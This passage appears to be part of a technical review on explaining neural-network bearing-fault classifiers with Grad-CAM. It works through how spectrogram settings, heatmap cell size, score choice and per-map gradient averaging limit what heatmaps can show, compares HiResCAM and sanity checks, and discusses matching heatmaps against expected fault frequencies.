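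Order maps separate rotating sources from fixed ones if the speed varies. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, computed spectra of a motor as it sped up and arranged both the spectra and their heatmaps by speed. When the other axis shows frequency in hertz, a resonance forms a line parallel to the speed axis and a rotating part forms a sloping one. Plotting orders instead reverses this pattern. At constant speed, the two maps differ only in their axis labels. For example, when the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) motor runs at 1,797 revolutions a minute, 60 Hz mains hum lies at order 2.00 and looks like a vibration that occurs twice per turn. At 1,730, the speed that CWRU's *Normal Baseline Data* gives for the highest load, the hum moves to order 2.08.

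Mey and Neufeld studied imbalance, which shakes the machine once per turn and produces a clear line at order 1. A bearing fault's energy instead lies in the ringing, so an order map of the raw vibration shows mainly a sloping resonance, with the fault's lines crowded together inside it around order 100. The engineer has to compute the envelope first and then divide its frequencies by shaft speed to bring out a line at order 3.585.

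The input also determines which spurious cues reach the network. On a logarithmic spectrogram, a higher amplifier gain adds the same amount to every point. Rescaling each spectrogram to the full range of values, as Liefstingh and colleagues did, removes this difference. An auditor can then rule out gain as a spurious cue for that input, but not for raw waveforms that haven't been rescaled.

### A spectrogram that is too slow for the blows

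The settings of the SKF study from 2021 make a good worked case, because the researchers chose them to resemble common practice. Each spectrogram covers 500 milliseconds at 12,000 samples per second. The windows are 256 samples long, overlap by half and have the Hann shape, which fades the signal to zero at both ends. It follows that

window length = 256 / 12,000 = 21.3 ms

advance per frame = 128 / 12,000 = 10.7 ms, or 93.75 frames a second

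width of a frequency bin = 12,000 / 256 = 46.9 Hz

At 1,797 revolutions a minute, the outer-ring factor of 3.585 gives 107.4 strikes a second. *Rolling Based on Multi-Source Time–Frequency Feature Fusion* found nearly the same frequency in the measured signal, with the envelope spectrum peaking at 107.5 Hz.

Half a second therefore contains about 54 blows but only 45 frames, and each window covers 2.3 blows. Frames can represent a repetition rate only up to half the frame rate, which is 46.9 Hz here. Resizing the picture to 112 by 112 pixels, as the SKF researchers did, stretches the 45 columns to 112 without adding information.

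The windows also smooth the blows away. Each frame averages the energy around its centre, weighted by the square of the window w. If the ringing is random from one blow to the next, a swell in energy that repeats at rate α keeps this fraction of its size:

R(α) = ∫ w²(t)·cos(2παt) dt / ∫ w²(t) dt

For the 21.3 ms Hann window, R is 0.08 at 107 Hz. The small fluctuation that remains appears at the wrong rate, because sampling 107.4 Hz at 93.75 frames a second aliases it to the difference, 13.6 Hz. Impacts at 80.1 Hz would alias to the same frequency, so a network could not use this fluctuation to tell the two impact rates apart.

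The strike rate might still show along the frequency axis, because regular blows produce evenly spaced harmonics, 107.4 Hz apart for an outer-ring fault and 162 Hz apart for an inner-ring fault. A Hann window spreads each harmonic into a hump. DSPRelated's *Simple Sufficient Condition Peak* gives the hump's width as four bins, which is 187.5 Hz here, and the minimum separation for measuring peaks accurately as 2.36 bins, or 110.6 Hz. The outer-ring spacing is just below that minimum, while the inner-ring spacing is above it but less than the width of a hump. Some ripple may therefore remain in the spectrum if the blows are very regular. If the interval between them varies by 1%, the harmonic near 3,000 Hz moves by 30 Hz and the ripple fades.

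### The slower modulations that survive

Borghesani and Antoni (2018) state in *A faster algorithm for the calculation of the fast spectral correlation* that, in general, the fastest repetition rate an analyst can find in the energy of a spectrogram's rows is roughly equal to the frequency resolution. With 47 Hz bins, strikes repeating at 107 Hz are too fast to detect, but a swell at the shaft speed of 30 Hz is detectable because it keeps 85% of its size and lies below half the frame rate.

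In an inner-ring fault, the damaged spot travels with the shaft in and out of the region that carries the load, so the impacts grow and weaken once per turn (*Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis*, 2025). The spectrogram can show this rise and fall, which repeats every 33 ms, even though it blurs the individual impacts. A network could use this pattern as a real effect of the damage, but it is weak evidence of an inner-ring fault because anything that varies once per turn, such as an imbalanced rotor pressing on a loose part, can produce the same rhythm.

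This spectrogram preserves almost nothing of the fault except the resonances, so a network trained on it could hardly have learned to use the strike rate. A warm resonance band in the heatmap is therefore little evidence of which feature the network would use if both were visible.

### The size of a heatmap's cells

Grad-CAM produces one value for each position in the chosen feature map. In the smaller SKF network the last convolutional layer has 37 by 37 positions, which cover 6,000 Hz and 500 ms. Each cell of the heatmap is therefore

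6,000 / 37 = 162 Hz high and 500 / 37 = 13.5 ms wide

A map needs at least two cells per repetition to show a repeating pattern. The cells must therefore span at most 54 Hz to separate the outer-ring harmonics and at most 4.7 ms to separate the blows. This heatmap's cells are too large to show the strike rate, even if the spectrogram preserves some trace of it. The larger SKF network's map has 56 by 56 cells, each covering 107 Hz by 8.9 ms. These cells are still too long to separate the blows, even though they are shorter than the 10.7 ms between frames.

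The cell size understates the blur, because each value in a feature map depends on a larger patch of the input, called its receptive field. To compute the field's width, start at one point and go through the layers in order. A filter or pooling window of width k adds (k − 1) times the current distance between neighbouring values, measured in input points. Pooling, the operation that shrinks a feature map, then increases that distance. For the smaller network:

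| Layer | Width of the receptive field | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, width 3 | 3 points | 1 point |
| Convolution, width 3 | 5 points | 1 point |
| Pooling, width 3 | 7 points | 3 points |
| Convolution, width 3 | 13 points | 3 points |

One point in the resized picture covers 53.6 Hz by 4.5 ms, so the receptive field of a heatmap cell is about 700 Hz by 58 ms. That is long enough to include six fault impacts, and the spectrogram's own windows extend it further. Neighbouring cells share 10 of their 13 rows. A cell centred on 3,000 Hz may be warm because of something at 2,700 Hz, and the map does not show this.

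Software enlarges the heatmap to fit the input, which hides how coarse it is. This turns 1,369 values into 12,544 coloured points, each a weighted average of a few neighbouring cells. The result looks smooth and detailed but contains no more information than the original 37 by 37 grid. An auditor should view the map with plain square cells before interpreting its shapes.

*XCM* (Fauvel, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose Grad-CAM heatmap does not need enlarging. Its filters move one sample at a time, and padding at the edges keeps each feature map as long as the input. Grad-CAM therefore gives a value for every time step, without stretching cells over several time steps. Neighbouring values still draw on overlapping parts of the input, because the receptive field is as wide as the filter.

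A sharper input does not help if the network shrinks it afterwards. In *Fusion of Quadratic Time–Frequency Analysis and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Al-Sa'd, Jalonen and colleagues (2024) replaced the spectrogram with a quadratic distribution, which avoids the usual trade-off between time and frequency resolution by comparing a signal with shifted copies of itself. This also creates false patterns between the real components, which the researchers had to filter out. They reduced each 0.1-second picture to 128 by 128 points, or 0.8 ms per column, which is fine enough to show separate blows. The network then halves the picture's width and height four times before its last convolutional layer. A Grad-CAM map from that layer has at most 8 by 8 cells, each at least 12.5 ms wide, which is too coarse to show separate blows.

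### The same calculation for a raw waveform

The network in *CS-SHAP* receives 2,000 raw samples, or 167 ms of the CWRU data. Seven pooling steps each halve the signal, so neighbouring values in the last convolutional layer are 2⁷ = 128 samples apart, which is the layer's total stride. At 12,000 samples per second, this stride is 10.7 ms, again longer than the 9.3 ms between outer-ring blows. The same steps as before give a receptive field of 642 samples, or 53.5 ms.

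A receptive field that long covers almost six blows, which is enough signal for the network to measure their spacing, but the heatmap has only 11 values to show it. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to simulated faults with 100 and 125 blows a second, they described the results as coarse. They attributed this to the varying timing of the blows, but the stride alone would have prevented the heatmap from separating them. At the simulation's 10,000 samples per second, the stride is 12.8 ms, while the blows are 10 ms apart in one fault and 8 ms apart in the other.

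Software can also easily draw the heatmap at the wrong position on the signal. This network has no padding, so the first of the 11 values describes a stretch of signal centred near sample 321. If the software spreads the values evenly over the 2,000 samples, it draws the first one around sample 91, which is 19 ms too early, or twice the time between blows.

### Settings that would show the signature

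Shorter windows make the blows visible as streaks. A 64-sample window that advances 16 samples at a time lasts 5.3 ms and gives 750 frames a second, and R at 107 Hz rises from 0.08 to 0.88. Shorter windows also reduce frequency resolution. The bins become 187.5 Hz wide and a steady tone spreads over four of them, so a resonance that shifts from 3.0 to 2.8 kHz would be hard to notice.

Half a second of signal now fills 372 columns, and the engineer has to keep all of them. Shrinking the input to 112 columns would leave 2.1 columns per impact, and any pooling along the time axis would then erase the pattern. A network that pools only along the frequency axis keeps the streaks, but its last layer has ten times as many columns to compute as the last layer of the smaller SKF network.

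Even a heatmap with a warm streak at every impact would not show that the network uses the strike rate. A filter that responds to single impacts would produce a streak at each one, whatever their spacing, and would respond equally to irregular knocks from a loose cover. Spacing involves at least two impacts, so it has no single position on the time axis for a heatmap to highlight.

In the envelope spectrum, the fault signature does have a specific position. Half a second of signal gives values 2 Hz apart, so the range from 0 to 500 Hz needs only about 250 of them. With three convolutional layers with filters of width 3 and two poolings that each halve the spectrum, the heatmap's cells are 8 Hz wide and the receptive field is 36 Hz. This is fine enough to separate BPFO at 107 Hz from BPFI at 162 Hz. A network with a total stride of 128 would have 256 Hz cells and merge the two, so an engineer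 cannot simply reuse a design made for raw waveforms.

The envelope spectrum requires segments longer than 1,024 samples. At that length, its values are 11.7 Hz apart and each peak spreads over 47 Hz, which barely separates the two fault frequencies. A ten-second recording contains 117 segments of 1,024 samples but only 20 half-second segments. This reduction matters less than the counts suggest, because segments from one recording are not independent. A more serious problem is that the engineer must choose a frequency band before computing the envelope, and a poor choice can leave out the fault. The heatmap also cannot reveal reliance on the frequency of a resonance, because the input no longer contains it.

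The CWRU motor's speed changes across its range of loads, which moves the BPFO peak by two frequency bins in the half-second spectrum. Dividing the envelope spectrum's frequencies by shaft speed keeps the peak at 3.585, but this requires a speed measurement for every segment, and a 1% speed error moves every peak by 1%.

A cyclic-spectral map can show both the strike rate and the ringing, with the frequency of the ringing on one axis and its repetition rate on the other. *CS-SHAP* computes one by taking the spectrum over time of each row of a spectrogram. The limit that Borghesani and Antoni describe applies here too, so 256-sample windows would again miss the strikes. *Fast computation of the spectral correlation* avoids this limit by also using the way energy moves between neighbouring frequency bins, but it takes more computation than the simple version. After the network's pooling, the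 heatmap's cells must still be narrower than about 27 Hz on the repetition axis, or the heatmap will blur the 55 Hz gap between outer-ring and inner-ring faults.

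## Computing the heatmap and knowing its built-in errors

Grad-CAM is quick to compute because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. But the heatmap depends on several choices in the computation, and one step can put the warmest part of the heatmap on a region that the network does not use, even when the input is fine enough to show the fault signature.

### From a class score to a coloured map

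Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method for photographs. On a spectrogram, it works as follows:

1. The network processes one spectrogram, and the engineer picks the score y of one class, such as "outer-ring fault".
2. The program computes the gradient of y at every position of every feature map in a chosen layer. The gradient is the rate at which y would rise if the value at that position rose slightly.
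3. It averages the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, position by position.
5. It replaces negative sums with zero.
6. It enlarges the result to the size of the spectrogram, usually by blending neighbouring cells.
7. It rescales the values and assigns colours to them.

Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and let each map have Z positions. Steps 3 to 5 are then

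w_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j))

A waveform or an envelope spectrum has one axis instead of two, so the feature maps are rows of numbers and one index replaces the pair (i, j). Nothing else changes. Suppose a network for envelope spectra has two feature maps with three positions each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Weight (average gradient) |
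|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, values | 0 | 4 | 1 | |
| Map A, gradients | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Map B, values | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Map B, gradients | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | −2 | 3 | −2 | |
| Without negative values | 0 | 3 | 0 | |

The finished heatmap is warm at position 2 and cold elsewhere.

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing the heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Deeper layers respond to patterns that are more specific to a class, but the fully connected layers that follow don't preserve position. In 2016, the researchers tried shallower layers of a ResNet, a common type of image network, and the maps distinguished classes much less clearly. An engineer who uses an earlier layer to get smaller cells may therefore get a map of everything that resembles an impact, regardless of which fault it belongs to.

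### Which score to explain

Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the class scores z into probabilities p that add up to one:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_i e^(z_i)

The original method uses z, the score before the softmax. However, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that use p. With two classes, "fault" and "healthy", their formula for the gradient reduces to

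gradient of p_fault = p_fault · (1 − p_fault) · (gradient of z_fault − gradient of z_healthy)

The factor p·(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and about 0.000001 at 99.9999%. It is the same at every position, so rescaling the heatmap normally cancels it. But the heatmap comes out blank or faint if the computer rounds the tiny gradients to zero, or if the program adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

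Mey and Neufeld ran into this problem in 2022 with vibration spectra and could not extract a map for the most confident predictions. They used label smoothing, training the network towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. This keeps the gradients usable but produces a different network. An auditor judging a finished classifier cannot retrain it and should use the score before the softmax instead.

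A heatmap of that score can also mislead by highlighting features that don't affect the choice between faults. Suppose a loud resonance adds 5 to both the outer-ring and the inner-ring score, while a peak at BPFO adds 1 to the outer-ring score and subtracts 1 from the inner-ring score. A heatmap of the outer-ring score makes the resonance look five times as important as the peak, but the choice between the two faults depends only on the peak because the resonance raises both scores equally. Lerma and Lucas prove that adding the same quantity to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the gradients of the scores by any amount, so two networks with identical output probabilities can have very different heatmaps.

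They favour probabilities in general but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with the earlier scores because of its vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite in its image tests, where Grad-CAM-family methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities. To examine why a network chose one fault over another, an auditor can avoid both problems by explaining the difference between the two faults' scores, z_outer − z_inner. The gradient of this difference does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, and anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

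According to *CASE* (2025), many methods in the Grad-CAM family produce nearly identical maps for different classes of the same image, so an auditor should compute a map for every class. If the outer-ring and inner-ring maps both mark the resonance band, they may show which band the network uses to detect damage, but not how it distinguishes the two faults. For a misclassified recording, the maps of the true and predicted classes are both useful.

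The "healthy" class is hard to explain with a heatmap because it has no signature. A network might compute the healthy score as 1 − 2a, where a is the response of a filter that detects impacts. In a healthy recording a is zero everywhere, so every product of weight and activation is zero and the heatmap is blank, even though the network relied on the absence of impacts.

### Negative values, colours and averages

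Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative sums because they want to show only what raises the class score. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. In an audit, the negative sums can matter as much as the positive ones. If all the healthy recordings contain mains hum and the faulty ones do not, a network may learn the shortcut of treating hum as evidence against a fault. The heatmap for "fault" would then show the hum in the same cold colour as an irrelevant frequency. The auditor can reveal this shortcut by saving the sums from step 4 and plotting them on a two-sided colour scale.

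Effects can also cancel before that step. If one feature map contributes 5 at some position and another contributes −5, the sum is zero, even though both contributions are strong. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) sets out the formulas of several variants side by side. One of them, Grad-CAM Elementwise, multiplies gradients and activations at each position and removes the negative products before adding, so it would show the 5 but still not the −5.

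Colour scaling can make a weak map look strong. Software usually divides by the largest value, so the warmest cell becomes 1, however small its original value. If the software also sets the smallest value to 0, a map whose cells all lie between 0.50 and 0.51 fills the whole colour range. To prevent this, the auditor can print the original minimum and maximum beside each map and use one scale for all the maps being compared.

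Mey and Neufeld set the top of their colour scale at the 95th percentile so that a few extreme values would not push all the others to the low end of the scale. As a result, the top 5% of values all get the same colour. In an envelope spectrum with 250 points, that is about 12 points, enough to include the fault frequency and several of its multiples. A minor peak at 60 Hz could be among them and look as important as a BPFO peak ten times as high.

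These details vary from paper to paper. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the Grad-CAM family, recommends that researchers report at least the model, the layer, the target, the scaling and any threshold. Without this information, readers can't tell whether two heatmaps differ because of the networks or because of the plotting.

A heatmap explains one decision, but engineers often average many of them to describe a whole class. Suppose a network relies on BPFO in 90 recordings and on hum in the other 10, and each map has the value 1 at the frequency used and 0 at the other. The average is 0.9 at BPFO and 0.1 at the hum frequency, which looks like a reliable classifier with a little noise. Counting the recordings whose maps peak at the hum frequency would reveal those 10.

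Averaging also requires each position to mean the same thing in every recording. It fails for raw waveforms because the impacts fall at different moments in each segment, so their warm patches average out to a flat line. It also fails for frequencies in hertz when the shaft speed varies. If the program computes the maps from probabilities, it should rescale each one before averaging. Otherwise, a recording classified with 99.9% probability has about 1/250 of the weight of one classified with 50%.

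### One weight for a whole feature map

The most serious error comes from step 3. For example, a single feature map might have an activation of 1 at a rig resonance and 3 at the fault band. If the network's final layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0, the class score is 2·1 + 0·3 = 2, all of it from the resonance.

| | Rig resonance | Fault band |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
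| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradients to (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number. The resulting heatmap is (1, 3), which peaks on the fault band. But deleting the fault band from the feature map would leave the score at 2, while deleting the resonance would reduce it to 0, so an engineer who trusted this heatmap would approve a classifier that relies entirely on the rig's resonance.

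HiResCAM, a method from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and only then adds the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σ_k ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)

Here it gives (2, 0). The values add up to the score of 2, whereas the Grad-CAM values add up to 4. Subtracting one formula from the other shows where Grad-CAM goes wrong:

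Grad-CAM − HiResCAM = Σ_k (w_k − ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)) · A_k(i, j)

This holds before either method removes its negative values. For a given gap between the local gradient and the average, the error grows with the activation, so Grad-CAM is least reliable where the filters respond most strongly. If the activations were reversed to (3, 1) and the gradients to (0, 2), the Grad-CAM heatmap would peak on the resonance, and a network that uses only the fault band would appear to rely on the resonance.

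The two methods agree if the gradient is the same everywhere within each feature map. This happens at the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each feature map (global average pooling) and then applies one fully connected layer. Every position contributes equally to the average and so has the same gradient. Draelos and Carin name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. The network that Fauvel and colleagues built for time series also ends this way.

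Many fault classifiers don't average over positions. Averaging suits photographs, where a cat can appear anywhere in the image, but in a spectrum the position of a peak distinguishes an outer-ring fault from an inner-ring fault. Engineers therefore have good reason to give each position its own weight, and this is the design in which the Grad-CAM heatmap can be wrong. Mey and Neufeld's networks, for example, keep all the positions and feed them into two fully connected layers.

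With two such layers, HiResCAM has no guarantee either. Draelos and Carin's proof that its map equals the network's own calculation covers only the last convolutional layer of a network with a single fully connected layer after it. Extra layers allow the score to saturate. Suppose a network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a)

where a is the response to impacts. At a = 3 the score is 1, and a small change in a does nothing to it, so the gradient is zero. Both methods give a blank map, although removing the impacts would lower the score from 1 to 0.

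Draelos and Carin also measured the averaging error on two image networks in 2020. The networks had a single fully connected layer, so the true contribution of each position was known, and Grad-CAM's maps differed from it in all 20 object categories. The researchers then showed paid online workers 250 pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, without saying which was which. For most categories, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the less accurate map looked more plausible. For sofas, 80% of answers called the Grad-CAM map more focused and 13% the HiResCAM map.

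Cai's argument for averaging is that single gradients can be noisy or vanish, while the feature maps reliably preserve the input's layout, so using one weight for each whole map keeps more of that layout. This may give a better picture of an object. An auditor, however, needs to know which positions the network used, and Cai agrees that averaging can lose the exact division of the score among positions. Both methods start from the same gradients, so adding the HiResCAM map takes very little extra computation. A region that is warm in Grad-CAM but zero in HiResCAM is warm because of the averaging.

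### A network that cannot see part of its input

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested Grad-CAM on networks that could not use part of the image. Any highlighting in that part is an error, which can be identified without guessing what the network relies on.

They first proved a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one fully connected layer. Its weights are random, as before training, except that all connections from the lower half of the feature maps to the score are zero. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the input is not blank, even in the lower half. The guaranteed minimum rises with the strength of the input at that position.

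The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The weights w_k are as likely to be negative as positive, and so are the weighted sums. Grad-CAM replaces the negative sums with zero, so the average has to be above zero. The proof does not cover trained networks, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore trained a realistic network, a variant of the image classifier VGG16, that could not use the bottom of the image. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers fixed the weights from the bottom nine at zero. The receptive fields of the remaining rows extend into the lower part of the image, so only the bottom 24% of the image had no effect on the score. The network still had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without this restriction. Each test picture combined two photographs of the same kind of animal, one in the bottom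 24% and one above it.

The error is the square root of the sum of squared heatmap values in the unseen strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM's error averaged 22.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points, and was almost the same, 21.6%, on pictures from an image generator. These percentages are not shares of the heatmap's area or of the sum of its values. The strip covers 24% of the map, but a uniform heatmap would score 49%, the square root of 0.24.

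| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Score in the unseen strip |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, with higher-order corrections | 28.8% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active positions more | 23.8% |
| Score-CAM | Change in score when the map masks the input | 19.9% |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score when the map is set to zero | 21.0% |
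| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern shared by the maps, whatever the class | 51.7% |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0% |

Every method that assigns one weight to each feature map failed to some degree, including Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which use no gradients. Switching between these methods therefore does not remove the error. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform heatmap. Maged and colleagues list a fault-diagnosis study that used Eigen-CAM alongside Grad-CAM on bearing and gearbox data.

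HiResCAM's formula gives zero in the blocked rows because the gradients there are zero. But the same formula can also leave blank areas that the network uses. HiResCAM left 61% of the image blank, although only 24% was out of the network's reach. The difference, 37% of the image, could affect the score through the receptive fields of the rows above. On a spectrogram, a cold band next to a warm one may likewise contain something the network uses.

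### Versions for vibration signals

A heatmap over a raw waveform shows which moments mattered to the classifier, but engineers need to know which frequencies did. *CS-SHAP* notes that such maps often need a Fourier transform to be interpretable. Several researchers have therefore built versions that show frequencies directly. Mey and Neufeld mention frequency activation maps, which give frequency-domain explanations for a bearing classifier that works on time signals. Maged and colleagues describe a related method, FG-CAM (frequency-domain-based Grad-CAM), which Kim and colleagues built for the guides that carry sliding machine parts. A multi-axis version, mFG-CAM, keeps the feature maps of the X, Y and Z vibration sensors separate, so it can show which frequencies matter on each axis.

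Taking the spectrum of a finished heatmap works only if its cells are short enough to resolve the rate of fault impacts. The cells in *CS-SHAP* are longer than the gaps between outer-ring impacts, so BPFO would appear at a false, lower frequency. Even with shorter cells, a peak at BPFO would show only that the warm patches repeat at that rate, not that the network uses their spacing.

*Multilayer Grad-CAM* (2023) addresses the loss of resolution in deep layers. It computes a map from each of several convolutional layers and takes their weighted sum, so that early layers supply detail and late layers supply class information. In its experiments, the combined map highlighted repeated impacts in the time domain and fault frequencies in the frequency domain. These results show only that the map is plausible. Adding layers does not fix the averaging error. In earlier layers, the gradients can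 vary by position even if the network ends in global average pooling, so the agreement between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM no longer holds there.

Other changes make the heatmaps smoother, which may not be an improvement for spectra. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), Grad-CAM's averaging already misses small or faint features. The paper also reports that Grad-CAM++ locates objects better but remains sensitive to noisy gradients, and that averaging its maps over noisy copies of the input can suppress fine detail. Maged and colleagues describe a fault-diagnosis method that blurs Score-CAM maps with a Gaussian filter to reduce noise. In an envelope spectrum, the detail lost to smoothing may be the narrow peak at the fault frequency that the engineer is looking for.

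### What the randomisation checks test

Researchers often defend Grad-CAM by noting that it passes the checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which test whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. This needs testing because a simple edge detector, which uses no information from any network, can produce pictures that look much like heatmaps.

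In the first check, the researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputes the heatmap after each layer. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In the second check, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them, which in the 2018 experiments meant more than 95% accuracy on the training data. This network cannot have learned the real relation between inputs and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of the original network.

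Grad-CAM passed both checks, but Guided Grad-CAM failed because its output barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Selvaraju and colleagues had introduced this variant to sharpen the coarse heatmap by multiplying it by a finer map of gradients. Applied to a spectrogram, it would produce crisp lines that may only trace edges in the image.

Grad-CAM's passing result depends partly on how the maps are compared. On one large image network, Grad-CAM scored close to the methods that failed when the maps were compared by structural similarity. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed on tasks designed so that only one object in the picture determined the label.

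Passing the checks is weak evidence that a heatmap is right, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. In the two-position example, with gradients of 2 and 0, Grad-CAM gives (1, 3) and marks the unused fault band. If the final weights are replaced with random ones, say −3 and 1, the average gradient is −1 and the sums are (−1, −3), so the heatmap is blank after the negative values are removed. The heatmap passes because it has changed completely, even though the original was wrong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues make the same observation about their own results, noting that Grad-CAM passes the checks yet highlights regions that cannot affect the network's output.

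Fauvel and colleagues nevertheless cite the checks as showing that Grad-CAM is faithful. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on a plant disease classifier, is more careful. Its Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform after randomisation, and it concludes from this that the maps depend on the learned weights. It tests faithfulness separately, by masking parts of the input and measuring the effect on the network's confidence.

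The label check is more useful for machine data if the auditor shuffles labels between whole bearings instead of single segments, so that some damaged bearings are labelled healthy and some healthy ones damaged. A network can fit these labels only by recognising individual bearings or their recordings. If its heatmaps highlight the same resonance band as the original classifier's, that band is not evidence that the original detects damage.

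## Comparing the heatmap with the expected fault frequencies

Engineers usually judge a heatmap by overlaying it on the signal and checking whether its warm regions fall where the fault should appear. Most published studies do this by eye on a few examples. A small number measure the match instead, which lets an auditor compare classifiers and estimate how large a match to expect by chance.

### Published comparisons by eye

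In 2023, Lu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network trained on Paderborn envelope spectra. They show heatmaps for two of the 576 test segments, one outer-ring and one inner-ring. Beside each, they show the four training segments whose whole heatmaps are most similar, and the four whose heatmaps are most similar within narrow bands around the fault frequency and its next two multiples.

The inner-ring test segment had a warm region near order 4.9, where the fault should appear. But the four training segments with the most similar whole maps had very little importance there, even though they belonged to the same class. The four segments chosen by fault bands did match, and the paper judges them to make more physical sense. However, they were chosen for their similarity to a segment with a warm fault band, so a match was likely. Counting the matches among all 192 inner-ring test segments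 would have shown how typical a match was.

Al-Sa'd and colleagues (2024) show one picture for each of four classes, joining the Grad-CAM maps of 80 consecutive segments. Each picture covers 8 seconds out of 35 minutes of recordings. They compared the warm regions with the motor's changing speed and found a moderate correspondence. They concluded that the network extracts fault-relevant features, but added that it should follow the speed more closely. The paper gives no criterion for a failed match, so a weaker correspondence might have led to the same conclusion. Their analysis found that the speed varied mainly at 8 and 9.15 Hz, but they smoothed the maps over one second, which removes more than 98% of any variation at those rates. The pictures can therefore show only slower changes in speed.

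Yoshimatsu, Taguchi and colleagues at the bearing maker NSK defended visual comparison more carefully in *Evaluating the Influence of Time Domain Feature Distributions* (2025). They trained a network to estimate the length of a flaked patch on a bearing's inner ring. A roller causes one shock when it enters the patch and another when it leaves, so the interval between the shocks indicates the patch's length. They marked both shocks by hand in four examples and compared them with the Grad-CAM maps.

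In three examples, the estimate was close and the map highlighted both the entry and exit shocks. In one of these, the network estimated the patch's length as 0.756 times the spacing between rollers, and the true value was 0.770. In the fourth example, it estimated 0.238 for a patch of 0.08, and the map highlighted only the entry shock. Yoshimatsu and colleagues conclude that accurate estimates rest on the same physical events that experts use. They add that a quantitative check would be desirable but would need angle sensors or high-speed cameras, which they did not have.

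This is better evidence than a match alone, because the map was wrong where the estimate was wrong. But it comes from four examples in a dataset with 220 test conditions, and the map may have been too coarse to show the exit shock in its proper place, which could also explain the failed match. The map has one value for every 16 samples. At the speed in question, a patch of 0.769 roller spacings separates the shocks by about 376 samples, so a patch of 0.08 separates them by only 39, or less than two and a half cells.

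Chen and colleagues (2026) note that all such comparisons are limited by the lack of a theoretical reference value for the attribution map, so an expert usually has to judge whether the map is physically plausible. The BPFO formula gives the position of a peak in the envelope spectrum, but there is no formula for the share of importance that a sound classifier should place there.

### Moving the importance onto a frequency axis

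To measure a match, an auditor needs the importance and the fault frequency on the same axis. A network trained on envelope spectra provides this directly. For a network trained on raw waveforms, *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* describes a way to compute importance over the envelope spectrum without retraining:

1. The Hilbert transform splits the waveform x into an envelope e and a phase θ, so that x(t) = e(t)·cos θ(t).
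2. A Fourier transform F turns the envelope into its spectrum z.
3. An extra layer in front of the network f rebuilds the waveform from z while keeping the phase fixed.
4. An attribution method scores each value in z by its effect on the output of the extended network:

g(z) = f(F⁻¹(z)·cos θ)

The rebuilt waveform is identical to the original, so the network's output does not change.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) developed the same idea for ordinary spectra and spectrograms in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*. A virtual inspection layer transforms the input to the frequency domain and back, so an attribution method can stop between the two transforms and assign importance to frequencies. They mainly used the layer with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among each layer's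 inputs, keeping the total constant.

Adding a layer in front of the network that rebuilds the same waveform does not help Grad-CAM. Its heatmap comes from feature maps inside the network, and the added layer changes neither these nor their gradients. To get a heatmap over frequencies, an auditor has to train the network on spectra before applying Grad-CAM, or use a different attribution method for this step.

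In 2023, Vielhaben and colleagues tested their layer on a network that detects which of four tones a signal contains. LRP placed 94% of the positive importance on the correct tones, and 80% when the signal was noisy. On a spectrogram with windows a tenth as long as the signal, these shares fell to 36% and 29%, because short windows blur neighbouring frequencies.

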